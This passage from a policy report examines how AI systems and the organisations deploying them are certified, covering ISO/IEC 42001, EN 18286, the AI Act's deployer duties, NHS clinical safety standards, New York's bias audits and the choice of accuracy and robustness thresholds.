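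The evidence is also limited because auditors work from samples, which they must state in their report. A client can declare source code or raw data confidential, in which case the certification body decides whether it can still audit the management system adequately. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless rate these certificates highly. They argue that an AI management system lets an organisation monitor the conditions in which a complex model operates and restrict the model's inputs and outputs, which partly makes up for the lack of agreed tests. They call the certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such models. This overstates the case, because hospitals that validated the sepsis program locally learned a good deal about a complex model without certifying anybody's management system. Their argument is stronger for the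 period after testing, when somebody has to keep monitoring the model. But the deployer mostly controls the operating conditions, so the argument supports certifying the hospital at least as much as its supplier.

### The provider's quality system under the AI Act

EN 18286, the only standard that the Commission has cited for high-risk systems, also concerns an organisation. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. This system must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things.

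EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in what the organisation has to aim for. In the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith explains that "quality" in the draft standard means compliance, so a provider cannot choose an easier goal.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
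| Who sets the objectives | The organisation | Largely the legislator |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

European standards bodies are also preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists its publication for January 2028. Adoption alone would not change the last row of the table, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

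EN 18286 changes less for the provider of a crowd scanner than CEN-CENELEC claimed when it announced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything." The presumption of conformity covers the procedure for testing the scanner, not the scanner's accuracy. The standard also does not deal with the police force that buys the scanner, sets the threshold and decides how many officers will check the alerts.

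### ISO/IEC 42007 and the dispute over joint certification

Product certification and management-system certification have separate rules and often separate assessors. A third ISO/IEC project, which became ISO/IEC 42007, raises the question of whether a scheme for AI should combine them. ANSI, the American member of ISO, proposed the project in June 2024 in *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (ISO/IEC, 2024). ANSI argued that certification of organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 was well under way, but that people who wanted to certify the AI systems themselves had no international guidance on setting up a scheme. It named Susanne Kuch, co-author of the defence of management-system certificates above, as project leader.

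ISO/IEC's first public draft, dated 2 June 2024, advises a scheme owner to make sure that somebody identifies the following for each AI system:

- its objectives, and separately its intended purpose, results and use;
- the stages of its life cycle that the assessment covers;
- the components under assessment, if the scheme allows assessment of parts;
- any related management system;
- its inputs, including the source, format and quality of the data;
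- its outputs and how people or other systems use them;
- the properties under assessment, such as accuracy or robustness.

The sepsis program shows why the draft separates objectives from purpose. The program's objective is to predict which patients will meet a definition of sepsis, while a hospital's purpose in using it is to treat patients sooner. The program can meet its objective without helping the hospital treat patients sooner, for instance if its alarms come after doctors have started treatment.

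Much of this list concerns context. The draft suggests that the intended use can reflect the competence of users, including children, older people and people with little experience of computers. A note adds that AI systems and their results depend on the context, and that each scheme "can take this into account", which leaves the choice to the scheme owner.

The draft lists 25 properties that a scheme could cover. Some early readers objected that assessing all of them would be nearly impossible, and the drafters replied that scheme owners could pick a few. The drafters also expected to drop any property that nobody could turn into a requirement. An annex was meant to match each property with a description, common controls, assessment methods and standards, but in June 2024 only the property names had been filled in.

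The most contested passage concerned "joint certification", in which a scheme combines product certification with certification of an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters recorded four views.

1. **Combine them.** Supporters held that trust in an AI system is best founded on certifying both the system and the AI management system of the organisation that develops, provides or uses it.
2. **Avoid a new name.** Many product schemes already include requirements for the manufacturer's management system, so the label would confuse the market. The drafters answered that some of these schemes merely check that the manufacturer holds a certificate. They wanted assessors to use the management system's controls when evaluating the product.
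3. **Certify the product.** An organisation with a management system defines its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and the result may fall short of what others would accept. Assessors should therefore concentrate on the AI system.
4. **Give ISO/IEC 42001 a smaller role.** The AI Act has its own requirements, and a framework built around one management standard would be less flexible.

New wording could settle the complaints about the label and about the prominence of ISO/IEC 42001. The disagreement over whether to rely on an organisation's own management system is harder to settle, because the two sides differ about what counts as evidence.

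The supporters' case also has a gap. They refer to the organisation "developing/providing/using" the system, so a vendor could satisfy them by certifying its product and its own management system. The hospital would then buy a system with both certifications, but nobody would have assessed the hospital. Elsewhere, the draft allows a scheme to require a certified management system from the user, but joint certification covers the place of use only if the scheme owner adopts that requirement.

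According to the German standards body DIN, the project moved to a formal enquiry draft in August 2026, with comments due by 3 November. The title has not changed since 2024, and ISO's public summary repeats the original scope word for word. The summary mentions neither joint certification nor ISO/IEC 42001. DIN Media's catalogue lists the enquiry draft at 24 pages. The 2024 version had 38, but drafting notes and a bibliography filled many of them. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

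The drafters meant the text as guidance without mandatory requirements, so a scheme owner can assess both the product and the organisation even if the final version does not provide for this. ISO already states that the auditing rules of ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a product scheme.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.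 Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

These duties cover much of what the sepsis and chatbot studies found to matter. But the conformity assessment takes place before the sale and concerns the provider, so no assessor checks whether the deployer is ready. An authority may investigate later, probably after something has gone wrong.

Article 9(3) of the AI Act limits the provider's risk assessment to risks that design or technical information can reduce, so it leaves out some risks that arise from how an organisation uses the system. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, criticises this restriction. He thinks the Act pays limited attention to fundamental rights because it is primarily product safety law. If a city uses a program to choose welfare applicants for home visits, applicants' rights are affected by how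 many visits take place, how investigators behave and whether applicants can complain. The provider can write advice about these matters but can't change them by redesigning the program.

It is reasonable not to hold a provider responsible for the conduct of a city's investigators, but then the city has to assess the risks their conduct creates. That is the purpose of the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Mantelero credits the European Parliament with adding this assessment to the Commission's proposal, which had emphasised fundamental rights but had not built them adequately into its treatment of risk.

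Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect in that setting;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

This is the closest the Act comes to assessing a system where it is used. Amsterdam, for example, would have had to consider how an unjustified investigation affects an applicant, which cannot be learned by measuring the program's accuracy.

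However, Article 27 covers few deployers. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to rank job applicants normally falls outside it. The article also covers only systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, so it doesn't apply to a public hospital using a sepsis program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

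The assessment is also first-party. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval before it starts using the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This avoids duplicate work when two offices of one agency use the same program in the same way, but it also lets a deployer adopt a description of someone else's setting, an example of the portability trap.

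Mantelero calls the design of models for assessing these risks the "elephant in the room" of the Act, and notes that there is little experience of assessing AI's effects on human rights. He wants the assessment to fit with the other procedures, including the conformity assessment. For years, English hospitals have worked under two standards that attempt something similar for clinical safety.

### England's paired safety standards

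The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two mandatory clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Each side must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with training in risk management. Each keeps a log of hazards and writes a *safety case*, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

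Take a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The two standards would work together as follows.

1. The manufacturer identifies a hazard: the program might leave out an allergy that the patient mentions. As a control, it requires the doctor to approve each note before the program files it.
2. The manufacturer gives the hospital its safety case and hazard log.
3. The hospital considers its own clinics. In one of them, doctors see a patient every ten minutes and are likely to approve notes without reading them.
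4. The hospital adds this hazard to its own log. It might allow more time between patients in that clinic, or regularly compare a sample of notes with the recordings.
5. The hospital's clinical safety officer approves the safety case before the program goes into use, and the hospital revises it when circumstances change.

The manufacturer's safety case depends on doctors checking the notes, and the second standard requires the hospital to find out whether they do. Neither organisation could do the whole assessment well, because the manufacturer does not know how busy the clinic is and the hospital does not know when the program tends to leave things out.

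In practice many organisations skip their part. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards in the National Health Service in England* (Oskrochi et al., 2025) used freedom-of-information requests to ask NHS organisations about the digital products they had deployed, and found that only about a quarter of roughly 15,000 deployments had full assurance under both standards. Missing documents do not prove that a product is dangerous, and some organisations may have done the work without recording it properly. But without those documents, the next person who has to change the system cannot use the safety case.

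AI products have the same problem. In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer at NHS England, warned that AI note-taking programs were widely used even though they did not meet NHS requirements.

One likely reason is that neither standard requires a third party to check the result. The clinical safety officer works for the hospital, and a busy hospital can put off the paperwork for a long time before anyone outside notices.

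### Outside assessment of American hospitals

The Joint Commission, an American non-profit, accredits or certifies more than 20,000 healthcare organisations. Hospitals can use its accreditation to qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, the reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It is voluntary, and the two organisations announced that a voluntary certification would follow.

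The American College of Radiology began a narrower programme, ARCH-AI, in 2024. It recognises radiology departments and practices that have a group responsible for AI, an inventory of their AI software, a documented process for selecting it and continuing checks on its performance. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects the software's results and information from radiologists' reports so that a site can compare its figures with those of other sites.

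The registry provides data on how particular programs perform at particular sites, which an ordinary management-system audit lacks. However, if the radiologist saw the program's answer before writing the report, automation bias will increase the agreement between the two and make the program look better than it is.

Both initiatives ask every site the same questions and expect the answers to differ. Many US hospitals already evaluate their predictive models locally, but not all do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used data from a 2023 survey and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61 percent had evaluated a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 percent had evaluated one for bias. The figures are self-reported, and some hospitals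 may have tested only one of many models. Even so, a large minority of the hospitals using models reported no local check of accuracy, so an accreditor that asked to see one would be asking for something new in many places.

Accreditation inspectors already visit the hospital, so an inspector who reviews how a ward handles medication can also ask a nurse what she does when the sepsis alarm goes off. But neither programme yet offers comparable evidence that recognised sites use AI more safely than others, and hospitals that volunteer were probably careful already.

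### New York's pooled bias audits

New York City also places a duty on the organisation that uses AI, but lets it meet that duty with data mostly about other organisations. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to make, or substantially assist, hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

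For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The city's rules allow the auditor to pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose that a vendor's customers include several large companies and one small engineering firm, all of which use its program for ranking job applications.

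| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,900 of 10,000 (29%) | 0.97 |
| Engineering firm | 120 of 400 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 3,120 of 10,400 (30%) | 2,915 of 10,100 (28.9%) | 0.96 |

At the engineering firm, women are half as likely as men to get through. The firm can still publish the pooled ratio of 0.96 because it contributed its 500 applications, even though they hardly affect the total. For a small firm in a large pool, the requirement to contribute does very little to tie the audit to the employer.

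Pooling is statistically sound when a firm has little data. If only ten women apply, a single decision changes their selection rate by ten percentage points, so the firm's own ratio is almost meaningless. A new customer has no data of its own. But 100 women are enough to show a difference as large as the one in the example, because chance alone would rarely produce it. The city could require auditors to publish the employer's own ratio next to the pooled one where there are enough applicants.

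The law also sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may still face liability under anti-discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it does not apply, or uses no such tool.

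Enforcement has not cleared this up. In a December 2025 report, auditors for the New York State Comptroller looked again at 32 companies that the responsible city department had reviewed. They found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

### Whether a certificate can rest on a low bar

These cases help assess the objection that an organisation with a certified management system has set its own objectives. Two hospitals could have the same sepsis program and the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The first has committed to measuring its false alarms every month and acting if there are more than five for each correct alarm, while the second has committed only to reviewing the program once a year. If both do what they promised, a patient could not tell from the certificates which hospital had made the stricter commitment.

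The auditing rules make this harder than the critics suggest. According to NABCB's checklist, the certification body must ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and that the scope includes all significant processes and risks. If the second hospital's risk assessment left out missed cases of sepsis, a competent auditor should object. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor no basis for failing a hospital that knowingly accepts ten false alarms for each correct one, because the standard contains no figure for acceptable false alarms. The audit also does not establish that the hospital obeys the law. It considers whether the management system can ensure compliance, and the rules state that it "is not a legal compliance audit".

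Organisations should be able to choose some of their objectives because hospitals' circumstances differ. A fixed limit on false alarms, for example, would be harder to meet where sepsis is rare. England's standards likewise leave each organisation to define which clinical risks it will accept. But patients and buyers should still be able to find out what the objectives are, and a buyer who relies on a certificate should ask for them along with the statement of applicability.

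Joint certification would partly answer the objection. The product requirements could set a minimum that no organisation can lower, and the audit could examine how the organisation uses the product. The critics' proposal to concentrate on the AI system would avoid relying on objectives the organisation chooses for itself, but it would leave out the staff, the threshold and the response to alarms.

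The compliance findings also suggest that a lack of outside checks is a more pressing problem than lenient requirements. Local Law 144 sets no threshold for the impact ratio, yet investigators found audits from fewer than one employer in twenty. NHS organisations could decide for themselves which risks to accept, yet most deployments lacked full assurance. In both cases the organisation could neglect its duty for years without an outsider checking. A certified organisation must admit auditors at least once a year, and even an auditor who accepted a hospital's objectives without question would notice a missing safety case.

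## What a standard can fix for every setting and what it must leave open

An auditor can hold a hospital to its own limit on false alarms, but the hospital still chooses the limit. A technical standard could set the limit instead, by prescribing the test and the result a system must reach. A *horizontal* standard would cover AI systems in every sector, while a *sectoral* standard would cover one, such as health care or the railways. EU documents also call sectoral rules "vertical". The more the right test and result vary between uses, the less a horizontal standard can prescribe.

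### Robustness at four levels

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or surroundings change. For example, a program that sorts chest X-rays so that a radiologist sees likely cases of tuberculosis first might receive X-rays from a scanner its developers never used, from a patient who moved during the X-ray, or from a population with other lung diseases. Before the program can pass or fail an assessment, somebody has to decide which of these changes matter and how much performance it may lose.

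| Level | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | The program needs an "appropriate level" of robustness | Tests, measures and figures |
| Horizontal standard | The kinds of test, and what the provider must record | Which changes matter for chest X-rays, and the thresholds |
| Sectoral standard | Minimum results for this kind of medical use | Which scanners to sample, and how certain the result must be |
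| Provider's acceptance criterion | The exact result at which this program passes | Whether it works at a particular hospital |

A draft standard on neural networks from ISO (2025) illustrates what the horizontal level can contain. The developer describes the *domain*, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle, and lists the disturbances the system is likely to meet. The developer sets thresholds, justifies them in writing, and tests the disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations. Tests can also go outside the domain. For speech recognition built for the German spoken in Germany, a test with background noise is inside the domain and a test with Austrian German is outside it. The same procedure works for X-rays, speech and train cameras because the developer supplies the domain and the values.

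Bisconti and Galisai think horizontal standards should stop at about this point. These standards would define families of tests, covering inputs unlike the training data, failure under stress, and *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Sectoral standards would then add the targets. In their example, a standard for clinical triage sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of prevalence, and requires calibration to hold across demographic groups. A rail standard uses the same base tests with entirely different thresholds and operating conditions. For a program that watches the track for obstacles, the conditions might include fog and low sun, and the threshold might be the distance at which it must detect a person.

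The committee behind a sectoral standard also has to decide whether to limit how far performance may fall on unfamiliar equipment or to set a minimum level. Suppose program A finds 97 percent of tuberculosis cases on familiar scanners and 91 percent on unfamiliar ones, while program B finds 91 and 90 percent. A rule that performance may fall by at most five percentage points would reject A and accept B, even though A finds more cases on both kinds of scanner. A rule that a program must find at least 90 percent of cases on any scanner would accept both.

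Even with a minimum of 90 percent, the provider still has to decide how to allow for sampling error. Suppose it tests the program on 200 X-rays of tuberculosis patients from unfamiliar scanners, and the program finds 184 of them, or 92 percent. The true figure could plausibly lie between about 87 and 95 percent. The program passes if the measured figure has to reach 90 percent, but fails if the lower end of the range has to. To pass the stricter rule with the same 92 percent, the provider would need more than 700 such X-rays. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measures. This would show the uncertainty, but somebody would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

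### How the use case, the data and the model change the test

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that horizontal standards alone will leave providers with too much to interpret. They point out that to call a system robust, one has to say what must stay stable and against which changes. A filter that protects children from harmful videos must above all let through only harmless ones, even if it also blocks some good videos. A shop using a system to spot shoplifters may accept false alerts as long as the system catches most thieves.

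According to Tamponi and colleagues, which changes to test depends on the use case, the data and the model. A self-driving car needs protection against people who manipulate what its cameras see, while an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not. Images suffer from blur and bad weather, and text from typos and changes of style. Some models become easier to fool with manipulated inputs when they use batch normalisation, a common technique that improves accuracy.

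Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a classifier for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American X-rays. Both groups compared the AUROC before and after the change in images, but neither test could replace the other.

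The comparison is weaker evidence against horizontal standards than it seems. The two groups had different research questions, and neither was assessing a product for sale. X-rays can also be tampered with, and tissue slides also differ between hospitals, so an assessor might reasonably ask for both tests in both cases. A horizontal standard could list every family of tests and require the provider to justify leaving one out. But it could not sensibly prescribe how strong an attack the classifier must withstand, because that depends on who can access the images and what they would gain by altering them.

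### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Article 15 also requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices a provider must make before claiming that level. Each involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable. Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

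The provider has to choose a measure of performance. If one person in 1,000 has melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.9 percent of the time, so the share of correct answers is a useless measure in this case. It also counts a missed cancer the same as an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist. The provider can give missed cancers more weight, but someone has to decide whether a missed cancer counts as much as ten unnecessary visits or a thousand.

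If it uses several measures, the provider has to decide how to balance them. A common way is the *F-score*, which combines precision (P, another name for the positive predictive value) with recall (R, another name for sensitivity). The number β sets how much more recall counts:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Suppose program A finds 95 percent of melanomas and 40 percent of its alerts are correct, while program B finds 70 percent of melanomas and 70 percent of its alerts are correct. For every 100 melanomas, A misses 5 and sends about 140 healthy people to a dermatologist, while B misses 30 and sends 30.

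| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Program B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B ranks higher than A if β is 1, but lower if β is 2. A committee cannot decide which value to prescribe from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer.

The provider also chooses the test data. The test images can include enough women and enough people with dark skin but very few dark-skinned women, so the test could miss a serious failure for that group. Finally, the provider sets the pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if the program replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough.

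A horizontal standard can require the provider to make these choices openly and give reasons. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to go little further, because standards bodies usually avoid contested questions of value and because scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across fields. This lack of agreement is a good argument against a single horizontal threshold, but a weaker one against sectoral thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a clinical standard could align its thresholds with existing practice in health technology assessment, the evaluation of new treatments and devices.

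### The Commission's request and the state of the drafts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out what CEN and CENELEC must deliver. Where applicable, the standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking them. They may include sectoral specifications. The Commission accepts that standards cannot always deal with every purpose, but they must at least cover a range of technical solutions from which a provider can choose to suit its system's purpose.

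The Commission asks for more on accuracy. Where justified, the standards must establish metrics for certain kinds of system and suitably defined levels against which to measure their accuracy. The Commission also announces specific requirements for sectoral rules on human oversight, but the section of its request on human oversight contains none.

Tamponi and colleagues report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, wants a small number of horizontal requirements, with sectoral ones only where strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers in choosing tests for their particular use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. It seems feasible for procedures, since a standard can prescribe exactly how a provider must choose, justify and record a threshold. But the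 objection holds for the thresholds themselves, because a committee cannot make them both precise and suitable for every sector.

CEN and CENELEC at first covered accuracy and robustness in a single draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, shows that one stage of commenting on it closed on 6 January 2026. The draft was to include a method for adapting its general requirements to particular domains or applications. The committee has since split the work into separate projects on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, and the accuracy project began the same day. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector". That short description does not mention the method for adapting the requirements,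 though the committee may still include it.

Other drafts are further along, after CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work. In May 2026 they sent three drafts to their members for comment: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on cybersecurity. Risk management and logging are largely matters of procedure, which may be one reason agreement has come sooner. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the robustness project began. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it did with the previous one.

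### The case for uniform tests

Kuch and Kirmes would like assessors to have agreed metrics, thresholds and test methods as well as a procedure. They suggest that laboratories may also need reference datasets, possibly synthetic, to test against, much as they check their scales against reference weights. If a laboratory in Lisbon and one in Seoul get different results for the same model, neither country has much reason to accept the other's certificate.

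Uniform tests are also cheaper. Once a laboratory has built the equipment and trained its staff, it can test the next product at little extra cost, whereas an assessor who judges each system in its setting has to study every setting. Small providers are least able to afford that extra work. Uniform tests are fairer to providers too, because two equally good systems get the same result whichever assessor they go to.

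The most serious argument for fixing the metric and threshold is that judgement leaves room for leniency. A provider that chooses its own has an incentive to pick ones that its system meets, and an assessor who wants to keep a client has a reason to agree. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes a version of this called "fairness hacking". Some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so a developer can calculate several and report the one on which its system looks fair, without falsifying anything. Amsterdam's welfare program, for example, favoured different groups depending on the measure. Appeals to context are also hard for an outsider to check, because almost any bad result is harmless in some setting.

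### Common methods with separate thresholds

This case supports common methods much more than common thresholds. If a clinical standard and a rail standard build on the same tests, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, laboratories can reuse their tools and expertise while each sector sets its own threshold. For Lisbon and Seoul to recognise each other's certificates, they need to measure the same thing and agree on the threshold for that kind of product, but hospitals and railways do not need to share a threshold. Kuch and Kirmes themselves call for certification schemes specific to sectors and technologies, so they are closer to Bisconti and Galisai than their demand for objective measures might suggest.

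Common methods also need to allow for the fact that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, so two careful laboratories may not get identical results. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define reproducibility as the stability of the measured properties. For example, the laboratories would have to find the same sensitivity within a stated margin, even if the program missed different patients in each test.

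A single threshold for all sectors would not prevent leniency either. If the committee set it low enough to allow harmless uses, it would be too low for dangerous ones. Even within medicine, a fixed alarm score would have caught very different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals.

Leniency within a sector is harder to prevent. One remedy is to make providers set their thresholds before they test, and ISO's draft on neural networks calls for this at the start of a project. But a developer that has not set a threshold by then can do so during development, based on the model's baseline performance. By then it knows how well the model works under normal conditions, so it can more easily choose a threshold the model will pass. An assessor should therefore ask when the provider set the threshold as well as why.

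Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository in which the standards bodies would collect recommended tests for each kind of use. Providers could suggest new methods, so the repository could keep up with the technology better than a standard that takes years to write. It would also reduce the guesswork for small providers. However, providers would help write the list they later choose from, so somebody independent would have to vet the entries.

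In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, distinguishes *compliance assurance*, which compares a system with an existing standard, from *risk assurance*, which examines in an open-ended way how a system works and what harm it could do. Certification is a form of compliance assurance and needs an independent third party. Impact assessments are a form of risk assurance, for which knowledge of the setting matters more than independence. CDEI suggests using compliance assurance for basic quality and safety problems that occur in many settings, and leaving more specific problems to people who know the deploying organisation.

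This answers the objection about cost well, because nobody has to study a particular setting to find a problem common to all of them. It answers the objection about leniency less well, because the least independent people decide the questions that need the most judgement. CDEI acknowledges that large organisations with dedicated staff will handle these questions more easily than small ones, and recommends that an outside body then test the organisation's own work.

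CDEI also warns against using one kind of assurance in place of the other. New York's Local Law 144 illustrates the danger, because it makes bias audits, which CDEI counts as risk assurance, a compliance requirement without setting a pass mark.

### A catalogue applied to an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out an assessment that uses the same questions for every system. They used a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed the emotion recognition software of an art installation called RIOT. A visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face. The software classifies their expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes course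 accordingly.

The catalogue led to improvements. The original training images had no information on gender, race or age, so nobody could answer the catalogue's fairness questions. Autischer and colleagues added images and demographic labels, rebuilt the model and retested it. Its accuracy rose from 54 to 68 percent.

| | Result | Judgement by Autischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% | Passes, because the minimum is 60% |
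| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 points | Acceptable |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.61% | Tolerable, because they are not the main audience |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% | Acceptable, because the operator can prevent blur |

The catalogue required the assessors to examine these groups and conditions but did not specify which results were good enough. Autischer and colleagues do not explain why the minimum is 60 percent or why a gap of 7.85 points is acceptable. They excuse two results below 60 percent by pointing to the setting.

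The excuses are reasonable for an art installation, where a misread face only changes the plot of a film. If a care home used the same software to notice frightened residents, the result for people over 70 would matter most. Autischer and colleagues accept that the weakness would have to be fixed before the software could be certified for other uses. Under a rule that every age group must reach 60 percent, the artwork would have failed for little benefit, and 60 percent might still be far too low for the care home.

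The exercise also supports some of the worry about leniency. Autischer and colleagues assessed a system they had built themselves. For lack of time, they covered only reliability and fairness and left out other dimensions with the same level of risk. This did no harm in a research project, and they published the figures, so readers can disagree with their judgements, but a commercial provider might publish only the verdict.

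A horizontal standard could require a calibration test in every setting, because comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy involves nothing specific to art or care homes. The original model had an average confidence of only 27 percent, when a pure guess among four emotions would give 25. Autischer and colleagues counted the rise to 78.7 percent in the new model as a gain in reliability. But the new model is right only 68 percent of the time, so if both figures cover the same predictions, it is overconfident. A calibration test would have checked for this.

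### What assessors need to know

An outside assessor would need to know three things to review this assessment, and few people know all of them well. She would need to understand enough statistics to compare the confidence with the accuracy, know that EU law prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and have some idea of who visits the installation.

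Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts about the skills that AI assessment requires. The interviewees broadly agreed on technical knowledge, familiarity with law and policy, and experience of risk management. Because one person is unlikely to have all three in depth, they recommended teams of specialists. Knowledge of the sector also matters. One interviewee with a background in auditing said, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Someone who has studied how discrimination works in housing markets, for example, may be better able to design a fairness test for a system that allocates homes.

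If horizontal and sectoral standards were both in force, assessors and authorities would have to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a health regulator and a digital regulator could each assume that the other had checked a particular safeguard. They recommend cross-training and cooperation between the authorities.

The interviews are limited evidence because the sample is small and people who assess AI for a living have an interest in seeing their work become a recognised profession. The interviewees also disagreed about how to apply the three kinds of knowledge. Some felt that standards limit an assessment's scope and results, which is a risk if an assessor does only what the checklist requires. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying assessors in separate tracks for different specialisms, which would let a railway company, for example, check whether an assessor knows about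 trains.

A personal certificate would not show that two competent teams reach the same verdict, which is what advocates of uniform tests care about. Laboratories check for such agreement through *proficiency testing*, in which several of them measure the same sample and compare results. Kuch and Kirmes list it among the established conformity assessment activities. An accreditation body could test judgement similarly by giving several teams the same file on the art installation and comparing their decisions about visitors over 70. If the teams disagreed widely, the committee writing the sectoral standard would know where the standard needs a firmer rule.

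## Certificates that state their assumptions, and what happens when these stop holding

Autischer and colleagues accepted their emotion recognition software's weak results on blurred images because the operator of the art installation can prevent blur. Their verdict therefore holds only where the operator prevents it. A certificate could list the conditions behind its result and leave whoever installs the system to check them. Makers of software, car parts and aircraft equipment already work this way because they seldom know in advance where their products will be used.

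### Security evaluations with assumed surroundings

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems and firewalls. ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408, and *Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026) is the newest edition of its first part. Under the previous version, Common Criteria (2022), the developer accounts for the place of use by describing the threats to the product, the security rules of the organisations that will use it, and *assumptions* about its surroundings. The developer might assume that users have had enough training, that nobody writes down a password, or that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network.

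The evaluators treat these assumptions as true and do not test them. Their result is therefore conditional:

product meets its requirements + surroundings meet their objectives → security problem solved

The evaluation covers only the product, so the buyer has to find out about its surroundings. If an operating system needs a firewall, for example, another laboratory may evaluate the firewall, but that does not affect the operating system's evaluation.

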